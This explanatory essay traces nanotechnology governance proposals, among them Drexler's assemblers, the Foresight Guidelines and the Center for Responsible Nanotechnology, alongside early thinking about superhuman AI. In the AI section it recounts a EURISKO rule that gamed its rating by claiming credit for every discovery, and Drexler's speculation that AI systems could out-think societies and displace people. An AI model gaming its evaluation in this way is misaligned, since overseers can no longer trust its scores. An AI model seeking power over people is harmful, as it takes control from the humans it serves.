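# Nanotechnology governance proposals and early thinking about governing artificial general intelligence

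## What was molecular manufacturing, and why did the same people worry about superhuman AI?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Nobody has built such a machine. The physicist Richard Feynman raised the idea of arranging matter atom by atom in 1959, and the American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed it into a programme in a technical paper in 1981 and a popular book in 1986. Over the next two decades or so, a small community tried to plan how the world should govern the technology before anyone had it. Many of the same people were also thinking about artificial intelligence that would surpass humans. The two interests were connected because, in Drexler's book, each technology speeds up the other, and his plan for surviving molecular manufacturing relies on advanced AI.

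### Assemblers and the arithmetic of copying

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler began with living cells, which already contain programmable molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, builds a protein by reading a strand of RNA and linking amino acids in the order it specifies. Drexler reasoned that biochemists who learned to design proteins could make simple machines from them, use those to make machines from tougher materials, and eventually build an assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build a wide range of structures, possibly including copies of itself. He pictured a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape of instructions, while conveyors bring in fuel and reactive molecules. The arm presses each molecule against the workpiece exactly where a bond should form. Chemists who mix ingredients in a flask don't have this control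 over where a large molecule reacts.

A single assembler could make nothing that a person would notice, so Drexler proposed having assemblers make more assemblers. His replicator is an assembler together with everything it needs to copy itself: the tape, the tape reader, some chemical processing and a small computer. Later writers used the term "autonomous replicator" for a device that carries both the machinery and the instructions for copying itself. Drexler thought that with tons of replicators, a factory could grow a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day.

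The speed of copying follows from two assumptions. Drexler estimated that a replicator would contain fewer than 150 million atoms and rounded up to a billion to be safe. He also assumed that it could place a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. At that rate, each copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium takes to copy itself under good conditions.

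Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. Every copy also copies itself, so the population doubles each round instead of growing by one, and reaches 2^36, or 68,719,476,736. Drexler gave the figure as "over 68 billion". He also claimed that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Both claims hold up on a rough check. A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, so reaching a ton takes some 66 doublings (18 hours) and reaching the mass of the Earth some 138 (38 hours).

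Drexler pointed out that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before that. The arithmetic gives the speed of growth while supplies last, but how far the growth goes depends on whether the machines can get raw materials outside the bottle. The scenario in which runaway replicators consume the natural environment is called grey goo. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, preferred the term "global ecophagy" and later tried to quantify the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*.

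Grey goo made the book famous but did Drexler's cause a good deal of harm. In a history of its first thirty years, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, called the scenario a major impediment to getting scientists to take him seriously. Researchers did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. By then, Drexler and others had concluded that swarms of free-moving assemblers were an inefficient way to make things, and had turned to the nanofactory, a proposed self-contained appliance about the size of a microwave oven. Its molecular machinery would be fixed in place inside, so it could not get loose and consume the natural world. But one nanofactory could still make another, so production could still multiply very fast, and the worry about weapons remained.

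### Could it work?

It is still unsettled whether molecular manufacturing is possible. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, Khushf (2004), a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, quoted Smalley's charge that Drexler was "in a pretend world where atoms go where you want". Khushf added that only one company, Zyvex, had the stated goal of building assemblers, and that many scientists regarded the idea as science fiction.

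Official reviews did not settle whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. At Congress's request, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined the question in a 2006 report. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them to predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of real systems. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive and said it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Its criticism seems to have been aimed at the free-moving assemblers proposed in 1986, and it is unclear how much of it applies to nanofactories.

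Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the few people it interviewed thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. The two most optimistic, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, said that a version able to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. The others expected it later. Three years later, Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, still wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. So nobody has been able to test the governance proposals on the machines that prompted them.

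### Why artificial intelligence came into it

An assembler needs a design to build from, and designing a product with trillions of precisely placed atoms takes a great deal of work. Drexler therefore expected computers to take over engineering gradually. He was impressed by EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford that varied its own rules of thumb and kept the ones that rated well. Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval war game, running it overnight and culling the results in the morning. He won the national championship with its help in 1981 and 1982, and gave the program about 40 percent of the credit.

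Molecular machines would in turn help create AI. Drexler admitted that programming a truly intelligent machine would take new science, which put it beyond firm prediction. Molecular machines offered a way around this because they could map a brain, cell by cell, and engineers could then copy the pattern into faster hardware without understanding how thought works. By comparing synapses with electronic switches, he estimated that the hardware would be about a million times faster than a brain, though he called the estimate crude. At that speed, a block of circuitry the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts, would do a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds. The arithmetic is correct if the millionfold estimate is, since a year of eight-hour days is about 10.5 million seconds.

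Better design software would bring assemblers sooner, and assemblers would then build the hardware for much better software. Someone who believed both claims and worried about assemblers had good reason to worry about superhuman AI too. Drexler also wrote that AI systems able to build better AI systems would allow "an explosion of capability" with effects that were hard to anticipate.

Drexler described the dangers of replicators and AI in nearly the same terms. Replicators might out-compete living things, and AI systems working together might out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, gain enough knowledge and power to displace people. In both cases, he thought the new danger of machines running out of control should not distract from the older problem of governments using them. A state with replicating assemblers could duplicate its arsenal from superior materials within days.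 A state that also had AI would no longer need its people as workers, soldiers or administrators, and Drexler expected totalitarian states to get rid of them.

### What the book proposed

Most of the safeguards in the book concern assemblers. Drexler thought accidents would be fairly easy to prevent, because engineers would design a replicator from scratch and could leave out whatever lets living things survive in the wild. They could give it a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. They could also have it store several copies of its instructions and compare them, so that errors don't build up into mutations. He worried more about theft and deliberate misuse, because the designers would then face intelligent opponents.

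Drexler's sealed assembler laboratory was meant to let anyone experiment and take out information, but no matter. The device is about the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. Its working space, no wider than a human hair, sits inside concentric shells of sensors and diamond composite, together with an incendiary charge. If anyone tries to open the device, the charge burns everything inside at a temperature that no material survives. A user who invented something good would submit the design to a public safety review, after which limited assemblers, programmed to make only approved products, could make it for everyone. Drexler also had a political purpose, since people who can already make almost anything they want have less reason to steal an unrestricted assembler or develop their own.

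He expected all this only to delay the danger. He thought someone hostile would eventually build a dangerous replicator, and he wanted active shields in place by then. These would be automated defences that find and destroy dangerous replicators, somewhat as white blood cells destroy germs. Engineers and hobbyists would develop the shields in sealed laboratories by pitting attack against defence, much as EURISKO had evolved its fleets, and would later test them in Earthlike environments in space.

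Drexler acknowledged that the plan left a gap between the first assemblers and a working shield. Nobody can build the shield until assemblers exist, and a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He considered how far "design-ahead", using simulation to design things that nobody can build yet, might close the gap. It would help a careful developer get the shield ready, but it would equally help an aggressor have weapons ready for the day the first assembler worked, so he counted it among the dangers too. He judged that even vigorous preparation would probably not prevent a period of danger.

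The outcome then depends on who develops the technology first. Drexler wanted the cooperating democracies to keep a lead large enough that they would not panic and cut corners. They would use it to build shields, through institutions as open as the mission allowed, and would invite the Soviet Union to take part. He rejected a balance of power because the machines would multiply so fast that falling a single day behind could be fatal. He acknowledged that the leader would hold a greater concentration of power than any in history. His remedy was the usual safeguards of liberal democracy, namely checks and balances, a free press and the rule of law, along with better procedures for settling technical disputes in public.

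The book offers much less for AI, with no equivalent of the sealed laboratory. Drexler relied on redundancy and variety. He proposed building systems out of many parts that check each other's suggestions, having different teams write them independently, and setting AI systems to check and balance one another as branches of government do. He concluded that AI systems could probably be made trustworthy, "at least by human standards". The argument is thin, and his favourite example, EURISKO, counts somewhat against it. One of the program's machine-generated rules reached the highest possible rating by being credited with a share in every valuable discovery, and Lenat had to teach the program to remove such parasitic rules.

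This weakness matters for the nanotechnology plan as well. To explain why the shields would beat every physically possible threat, Drexler supposed that the leading force would run automated engineering systems a million times faster than people for a year, gaining a million years' worth of engineering. The strongest version of his defence against replicators therefore depends on advanced AI that its owners can already trust.

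### The organisations

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year his book appeared, to promote the technologies it described and prepare for their risks. A sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, followed in 1991 and concentrated on technical research. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix set up the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, which focused on the economic and legal order that might follow molecular manufacturing. Phoenix also wrote a paper with Drexler.

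The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came from the AI side. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its supporters often called themselves singularitarians, which then meant people who worked to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence and make it beneficial.

These circles overlapped from early on. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. People at Foresight's meetings had argued about whether nanotechnology or AI would come first since the opening conference in 1989, according to the Foresight Institute's *nanotech and ai*, a post written some twenty years later. When Foresight started its news blog, Nanodot, in May 2000, the first item announced "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", Yudkowsky's plan for a machine that could understand and rewrite its own source code. In 2001 the Singularity Institute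 published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to build advanced AI whose own goals are reliably beneficial to people, with a printed endorsement from Drexler. These links show that the two groups read each other's work and took it seriously, although they disagreed about regulation.

An early use of the term "artificial general intelligence", now the usual name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, was in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He argued that assembler-based nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence had implications far beyond the "revolution in military affairs" that Pentagon planners were discussing, and he contrasted self-replicating manufacturing with nuclear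 weapons, which had produced a stalemate.

### Joy's alternative

These ideas reached the wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. People listened partly because of his standing in the computer industry. In Khushf's summary, Joy warned of catastrophe from the convergence of nanotechnology, genetics and information science, with runaway assemblers among the risks, and argued that humanity must refrain from developing all such technology. Deciding not to develop a technology at all because of its dangers is called relinquishment. The environmental writer Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy in calling for a moratorium.

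Drexler had argued against this position fourteen years earlier. If one country gives up the research, he wrote, it hands the lead to another, quite possibly a more repressive one. A worldwide treaty, he argued, would face two problems that nuclear arms control does not. Biochemistry shades into nanotechnology and ordinary computing shades into AI, so there is no natural line at which to stop. Inspectors also cannot count microscopic replicators the way they count reactors, or find a program on somebody's computer. The remaining option is to enforce a ban by conquest, which would create a dominant military power that nobody could trust to restrain itself. He did think activists could be useful if they pressed for selective delay rather than a complete halt to the research.

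The point about verification is strong, and Joy's proposal needs an answer to it. But Drexler's alternative also requires a lot of trust, because it depends on the right countries winning a race and behaving well once no rival can check them. A reader in 2000 could reasonably have found both prospects alarming.

Foresight Institute's own members took up the question of whether to embrace or relinquish technological advances, which was on the agenda for the institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering*. By then the institute had put a good deal of work into a third option, guidelines under which developers could continue.

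## What did the Foresight Guidelines ask for, and would the safeguards have worked?

The Foresight Guidelines are voluntary rules for people who might one day develop molecular manufacturing. They ask organisations that sponsor such research to adopt them, on the reasoning that a field with sensible rules of its own is less likely to end up with poorly informed rules from outside. Most of the technical rules concern self-replicating machines. These rules would probably have worked well against accidents, but they would have done much less against someone who deliberately tried to build a dangerous replicator, a limitation that the later versions' main author admitted.

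### From workshop to scorecard

The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999 to draft the guidelines. The participants included Drexler, Christine Peterson, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. They agreed on a draft and discussed it at further meetings that year.

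They were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared in April 2000. Freitas reviewed the draft critically, Merkle and Jacobstein revised it, and in May the institute invited Joy, the best-known advocate of giving up the technology, to discuss version 3.6. He helped to improve the guidelines, with suggestions that included requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute released version 3.7 to the public on 14 June. In the press release, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), it estimated that full development was still decades away, which left time for open discussion.

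Jacobstein had noticed that companies and government agencies used self-assessment in their quality programmes, so for version 4, in 2004, he rewrote the rules as three scorecards, one each for professionals, industry and governments. Users score themselves from zero to five on each item. Version 6, a draft of April 2006, kept the scorecards and added a much longer discussion of risks and treaties.

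The guidelines' position on replicators also changed. In version 3.7 the group mainly asked developers to put controls on them. By version 4, Drexler and Phoenix had argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that factories could do without them. The new scorecards gave points for designs with no self-replicating machines and allowed exceptions only in "approved and controlled circumstances". In version 6, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) narrowed the target to autonomous replicators. He thought non-autonomous ones could be useful in medicine and environmental monitoring, under many layers of control, so the last version is somewhat looser on this point than the one before it.

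### The three layers of version 3.7

The Foresight Institute arranged version 3.7 in three layers, running from general policy down to engineering.

The top layer is a set of principles for the whole field. Developers should follow professional guidelines, misuse should lead to legal liability or prosecution, and regulators should have clear mandates and no more power than safety requires. One principle separates the products of molecular manufacturing from the technology for developing it. Anyone could have products that didn't threaten global security, but the group wanted only people who had accepted the rules to have the development tools. This distinction works for most products, but a nanofactory that can make another nanofactory is both a product and a tool, and the group didn't explain how to decide which rule would apply to it.

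The middle layer covers development. Its first rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The other rules in this layer don't use the word "must". Under them, developers should copy information without errors, limit the spread of replicating systems, make them traceable and study their environmental effects. The group "discouraged" evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system. This is surprisingly mild, because a replicator that evolves could in time escape all the other controls.

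The bottom layer contains the design rules, and most of the technical interest is there.

### How the built-in controls would work

The safeguard in Drexler's 1986 book, which makes machines depend on an artificial "vitamin", works only while the vitamin is scarce outside the laboratory. Someone who steals the machines and some of the vitamin can run them until it is gone, or indefinitely if they learn to make more. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a later proposal for self-replicating machines on the Moon, has a version that would be harder to get around. The machines would depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth, so people on Earth could stop the replication by ending the shipments.

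Under the broadcast architecture, the replicating machines hold no blueprint and act only on instructions sent from outside. A central computer sends each step to a large number of simple constructors, and a constructor that escapes does nothing because it no longer receives instructions. Ribosomes also depend on instructions from elsewhere in the cell. In their book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) considered this architecture one of the two main routes to safe replication, along with the vitamin. They pointed out that the safety is easiest to see when the computer is a large object under direct human control. The transmitter is then the weak point, since anyone who takes it over or imitates its signal can command the constructors. Jacobstein's version 6 of the guidelines has the transmitter encrypt its instructions, which makes imitation harder but does not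 protect against a hostile insider.

The group also wanted designers to route control signals throughout the device, so that its parts would not work separately. This would make it harder to remove an assembler's arm and attach it to an unrestricted controller. Freitas and Merkle gave a related reason for spreading out the controls, which concerned replicators that copy themselves by inspecting their own parts instead of reading a stored description. If a single component prevents evolution and a random fault disables it, the machine's descendants may inherit the fault and evolve freely. They recommended placing the controls at many sites, so that a copy that lost them would not work at all.

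A termination date is the date on which a device stops. It has to be a fixed date that every copy inherits, because limiting each device's lifespan would not end the line of descent, just as bacteria persist although individual bacteria die. Even a fixed date does little to limit growth if it is far off. At Drexler's rate of one copy every 1,000 seconds, a single day allows 86 doublings, and with unlimited supplies one replicator of his estimated size could become roughly 1.5 million tonnes of replicators. Reynolds mentioned a limit on the number of generations, which controls growth better because twenty generations yield about a million machines, however fast they copy.

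Audit trails record what a replicating system has made. An inspector can use them to find out where a batch of machines came from and whether someone altered the software, which matters if courts are to hold developers liable. But they don't physically prevent anything, and someone who builds a replicator in secret will leave the recorder out.

### Why encrypt a blueprint?

The least obvious design rule applies to any replicator that carries a full description of itself. To stop the replicator from evolving, designers should encrypt the description so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". A separate rule in version 3.7 uses encryption for its usual purpose, secrecy, to discourage piracy. Yudkowsky later took up the rule against evolution in writing about AI.

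Evolution needs small changes that pass from parent to offspring. If a replicator stores its blueprint as plain text, a copying error that flips one bit changes one instruction. Most such changes are harmful, but a few produce a machine that still works and differs slightly from its parent. Over many generations, selection may favour machines that copy themselves faster or need less of their vitamin.

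A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in fixed-length blocks, commonly of 128 bits. With a good cipher, changing any one bit of the input changes each bit of the output about half the time, and the same is true of decryption. So if a copying error flips one bit of the encrypted blueprint, about 64 of the 128 bits in that block will be wrong after decryption, and the machine gets nonsense instead of an instruction.

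The decrypted block is effectively a random choice from 2^128 possibilities, only 128 of which differ from the correct block by a single bit. The chance of getting one of those is 128/2^128, or about 4 in 10^37. A ton of Drexler's replicators would contain about 2^66 machines. If each made one copying error, the chance that any of them ended up with a single-bit change would be about 3 in 10^17, so the small steps that evolution needs would practically never occur.

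But the method of encryption matters, and the Guidelines do not specify one. Some methods use the cipher to generate a stream of random-looking bits and combine it with the data one bit at a time. With these, a single error in the stored blueprint produces a single error after decryption, so small variations are possible again. If engineers encrypt each block separately, a garbled block leaves the rest of the blueprint intact, and the machine may survive if it doesn't need the damaged part. A copying error that duplicates or drops an entire block also leaves every other block readable, and duplicated genes have been an important raw material in biological evolution.

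In version 4, the Foresight Institute stated the requirement more carefully, saying that any error must destroy the decoded information. Designers could come close to this by storing a check value calculated from the whole blueprint, then having the machine recalculate it before building and stop if the values differ. A 64-bit check would let through about one damaged blueprint in 18 billion billion. The check itself could also fail, so Freitas and Merkle's advice about spreading controls around applies to it.

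The format of a machine's description also affects how easily the machine can evolve. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-reproducing machines, advised describing the steps of construction instead of the finished parts. According to Freitas and Merkle, such a recipe makes a machine better able to evolve, so a designer who wants to prevent evolution should use a blueprint of the finished parts. The designers of the lunar machines chose error-correcting codes, which repair mistakes in the description before it is used for construction. These codes work well with encryption because they make errors rare and encryption makes the remaining errors useless to evolution.

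The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had speculated about self-reproducing machines in 1972, found encryption the most interesting idea in the Guidelines. He was thinking about hijacking, as when viruses take over a cell's machinery, and wondered whether cells had evolved their own encryption to stop them.

Encryption is weaker against a human hijacker than against mutation. A replicator that decrypts its own blueprint must carry the key, so anyone who can take the machine apart and read the key can edit the design and encrypt it again. A thief who only wants more of the same machines can use the encrypted blueprint as it is. Someone who designs a replicator from scratch can ignore the rule. Encryption also does not stop a replicator that never mutates from multiplying. If its makers gave it the ability to live off the natural environment, encryption would preserve that ability in every copy.

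### Accident and abuse

Most of the other controls have similar limits. They help a careful developer avoid mistakes, but they depend on the developer wanting to install them. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, judged that built-in protections would probably prevent accidents. He thought they would also help against abuse, which he considered the real problem, but that they could be overcome.

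Freitas and Merkle were more confident about safe design. They called a replicator "inherently safe" if it can neither survive mutation nor evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. They mapped 137 properties in which replicator designs can differ, and Jacobstein treated each as a possible point of control. They noted that people already live with many replicators, from yeast and farm animals to the engineered bacteria that Eli Lilly began using to make insulin in 1982. They wanted national and international law to prohibit designs that were not inherently safe, which goes further than anything in version 3.7.

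The insulin bacteria are a good argument that people can use replicators safely when they want to, but they are little help in judging the risk from someone who wants a dangerous one. In version 6, Jacobstein conceded that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get round most guidelines and embedded controls. He thought a terrorist group might, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator that could spread in the natural environment.

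His answer was a defensive system much like Drexler's active shields, though he acknowledged that attackers might turn it against itself. Freitas and Merkle reported that Joy thought such a shield too dangerous to deploy at all, and replied that stopping the research would leave the world without a defence when an attack came. This is a serious reply, but it no longer relies on the built-in controls for protection against deliberate attack, and depends instead on a defensive system that nobody had designed.

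Self-replication may also have been the wrong thing to watch for. The Foresight Institute blog post *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two nanofactories. The first makes tiny standard blocks from acetylene and assembles them into products. The second only assembles ready-made blocks. The second would be fairly easy to make self-replicating, since it does perhaps a tenth of the work and engineers could probably build it entirely out of blocks. Making the first self-replicating might take a hundred times as much machinery. Yet a hostile government trying to develop full molecular manufacturing would learn far more from the first, which can also build the second. A rule based on self-replication would therefore put the stricter controls on the machine that is less useful to such a government.

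### Enforcement

Because the group did not expect good intentions to be enough, it proposed cheaper insurance for developers who certified that they followed the Guidelines, which turned Joy's suggestion into an incentive. Those who refused would find it harder to get intellectual property, technology and access to markets, and developers would share advanced tools only with responsible parties who had agreed to the rules. Later versions of the Guidelines might become specific enough to support laws, with laboratory certification, random inspections and stiff penalties. The group expected enforcement to be imperfect but thought unpredictable inspections and swift punishment would deter many violators.

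Each of these depends on an institution that did not exist. An insurer can price a discount only if it can estimate how much safer a certified laboratory is, and there were no accident records for molecular manufacturing. Insurance also covers only losses that a company could conceivably pay, which excludes the destruction of the biosphere. Restricting access works while the responsible developers are ahead and outsiders need something from them, but it gives little protection against a government with its own programme.

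The scorecards did not solve this. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and founder of satellite and biotechnology companies, complained in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006) that they gave users no idea what to do with their scores. Adding up points also lets a company offset a dangerous failure with good marks elsewhere. The industry scorecard has eight items and a maximum of 40. A company that built replicators capable of evolving could score zero on the item that covers this, get full marks on the other seven, and report 35 out of 40, though a sensible inspector would fail it on that item alone.

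Reynolds made the most developed legal case for this approach, though he was not a neutral judge, having helped draft the Guidelines. He compared a ban, military control and modest regulation of civilian research, and preferred the last. He thought it very doubtful that the First Amendment to the US Constitution would let the government restrict research merely to prevent people from learning something. But he thought the government could restrict research for safety, and could require containment and the use of replicators that depend on ingredients not found in nature. He expected licences and export controls to be of limited use because nanotechnology was more like biology, which is easier to hide than a nuclear programme that needs rare materials and a large, conspicuous plant.

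He put more faith in "soft law", meaning professional standards and the expectations of colleagues. Researchers may notice misconduct that officials would miss, and they may follow a rule they believe in even where no court can enforce it. He also worried that severe regulation could be self-defeating. He noted that rules on workplace toxins were so demanding that the US safety agency had issued controls for only ten of the many suspected substances.

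Reynolds described the Guidelines as closer to advice for writing regulations than to regulations. He considered them a promising start. He also thought the careful work behind them might restrain Congress, which tends to legislate hastily when the press discovers a new technology. This is a reasonable defence of writing rules early, even imperfect ones. But it doesn't address his own point that abuse matters more than accident, because soft law has least influence on people outside the profession or hostile to it. He accepted that professional ethics would not be enough on its own.

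### The recombinant-DNA precedent

The group's main evidence that self-regulation could work came from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria. Some feared they might create, say, a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus. Leading scientists called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists at an international meeting at Asilomar, California, worked out the conditions for resuming them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conditions into official guidelines for the research it funded.

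There were two kinds of containment. Physical containment meant special laboratories and procedures, with the strictest for the experiments that seemed most hazardous. Biological containment meant using bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, and DNA carriers that could multiply only in certain hosts. The vitamin rule applies the idea of biological containment to machines.

Version 3.7 emphasised that privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review although they did not have to. The authorities gradually relaxed the rules, and version 3.7 concluded that the rules had achieved their purpose. Reynolds called this the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century. Dyson thought the Foresight rules "a bit too cautious" but was not very worried, because people could relax them later in the same way.

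The Asilomar precedent is weaker than this suggests. Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, found no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar, and concluded that the scientists who had seen no significant risk were right. Lewis was not hostile to the project, and his firm maintained the Foresight Institute's website. But if there was no danger, the absence of disasters does not show that the guidelines prevented any. The episode does show that scientists can agree on precautions, follow them and relax them as they learn more.

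The NIH also had leverage that the Foresight Institute lacked, because it paid for much of the research it regulated. Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, seems to have seen this, and suggested that funding agencies, even military ones, require grant recipients to pledge to follow the Foresight rules. That would have made the comparison with the NIH much closer.

Lewis attributed Asilomar's success to its narrow agenda. The participants asked how to contain the experiments safely, which they could in principle answer scientifically. They left out biological warfare, patents, genetically modified food and the distribution of profits, some of which were still in dispute decades later. He thought they were right, because a wider meeting might never have settled the safety question. If Reynolds was right that abuse was the main danger of nanotechnology, Asilomar is a precedent only for the easier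 part of the problem, not the part that worried the drafters most.

### Would a 99.99 percent ban fail?

The group did not endorse any treaty. It saw reasonable arguments on both sides but feared that restrictions would put the United States and other law-abiding countries at an economic and military disadvantage. It also argued that only a perfect ban could avoid the risks, because if a ban were 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent would still develop and deploy the technology.

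It is unclear what the 0.01 percent is a share of. If it refers to countries, 0.01 percent of about 200 is a small fraction of one country. If it refers to researchers in a field of 10,000, it is one person, and the argument holds only if that person can finish the work alone.

That is a very strong assumption. Suppose that the whole field needs another 20 years and that a ban leaves 0.01 percent of the effort in place. If progress is proportional to effort, the evaders need 20/0.0001, or 200,000 years. If the ban begins when the field is one year from success, they still need 10,000 years. Progress isn't strictly proportional to effort, and a small group can find a shortcut or benefit from better computers and instruments built for other purposes. But to finish that last year's work within a decade, the evaders would have to be a thousand times as productive as the people the ban had stopped.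 They would also have lost the colleagues, suppliers and published results that researchers normally rely on.

The assumption becomes more plausible if a ban comes very late, or if design software improves until a handful of people can do what once took thousands. Reynolds quoted Admiral David Jeremiah, who pictured five clever people in a poor country turning the world upside down. That fear may one day be realistic, but in 2000 the institute expected full development to take decades even with open research.

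In version 6, Jacobstein wrote that signatories were violating the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale almost as soon as they signed it. The main violator was the Soviet Union, which had a superpower's resources. This is good evidence that a treaty without reliable inspection will not restrain a determined state, but it isn't evidence about what a tiny group could do. Jacobstein's argument about raw materials is better. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked in part because the materials are hard to get, but molecular manufacturing would need mainly carbon, which is abundant.

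The argument rests on two more hidden premises. The first is that the evader's first success would be decisive, so years of delay would make no difference, but delay might give others time to develop defences or find the evader. The second is that the Guidelines would handle the same evader better, but someone who ignores a ban can just as easily ignore a voluntary code, which has no force against them.

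Freitas and Merkle's argument about defence survives. They argued that a ban might leave the law-abiding majority without countermeasures, while a code would let them keep working. This could justify the group's choice of a code if open research produced defences faster than it spread the means of attack. That is far from clear, because Drexler had already conceded that a dangerous replicator is much easier to design than a shield. Version 3.7 of the Guidelines stated that a near-perfect ban "would" result in development by the evaders, but versions 4 and 6 softened this to "could".

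In version 4 the group gave a more specific objection to treaties, arguing that molecular manufacturing was a way of making things and should be classed with chemistry rather than with chemical weapons. Law students working with Reynolds had found that weapons based on molecular manufacturing might fall outside existing agreements. The group accepted that treaties might be suitable for particular weapons, but it still endorsed nothing specific.

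Rothblatt wanted a different kind of treaty. In a 2005 talk, she proposed an international organisation with exclusive rights to self-replicating technology. It would have competing laboratories on different continents, and every country could own a share. Her model was Intelsat, the treaty organisation that provided satellite communications. She objected that the Guidelines banned replicators outside controlled environments even where they might save lives after a disaster. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, supported her because he thought defences against hostile replicators would eventually have to replicate too. Her plan would at least put somebody in charge of deciding whether to allow such uses, though an organisation that earns its income from replicators would have a motive to play down their risks.

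### Rules ahead of the research

Zyvex was the first company to support the Guidelines, and Von Ehr endorsed them warmly. He employed Merkle and Freitas, however, so the endorsement did not come from an outsider. In version 6, Jacobstein recalled that the original goal was for research sponsors to adopt the rules, and admitted that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". He still thought the group had succeeded in starting a conversation that would be useful to researchers and policy makers.

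A company working on coatings or sensors had little to gain from the Foresight Guidelines, which linked its field with runaway replicators and criminal penalties. Rothblatt noticed that the Guidelines called self-replication unnecessary but still devoted nearly half their rules to it.

Lewis had a simpler explanation for why the comparison with Asilomar failed. In 1975 biologists had experiments ready but could not go ahead until they had agreed on rules. In nanotechnology, he wrote, none of the research needed over the next decade or so was held up for lack of advice on how to stop self-replicating factories from escaping. Adopting the Guidelines would therefore not have changed a laboratory's immediate work.

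## What did the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology want an international administration to do?

Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wanted an international body to be in place before the first nanofactory. It would decide what nanofactories could make, watch for rival programmes, and spread the benefits as widely as was safe. Treder and Phoenix were more worried about who would own the technology once it worked than about how developers should behave, which was the main concern of the Foresight Guidelines. They worked out the controls on nanofactories in some detail, but said much less about the body itself and very little about how it would deal with a government that defied it.

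### Why grey goo came low on the list

According to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), the eleven risks that the Center listed in April 2003 included grey goo, an unstable arms race, cheap and tiny weapons, economic upheaval and a black market. By the end of that year, Phoenix and Treder were calling grey goo unlikely, though still possible (*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, 2003).

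The Center concluded, mostly for engineering reasons, that nobody would make grey goo by accident. In a passage that Freitas (2006) quoted in *Molecular Manufacturing*, it explained that a grey goo device would have to do five things in one very small package: move around, keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a complete set of blueprints and the computers to read them, break down whatever it found into simple raw materials, and build copies of itself from those materials. The fabricators inside a nanofactory can only do the building, and they stop working if someone takes them out.

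Armies and companies would also have little reason to make it on purpose. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) thought that specialised machines that don't copy themselves would be far more efficient. Blackmailers and hobbyists might still make it, and he took the hobbyists seriously because people write computer viruses for fun.

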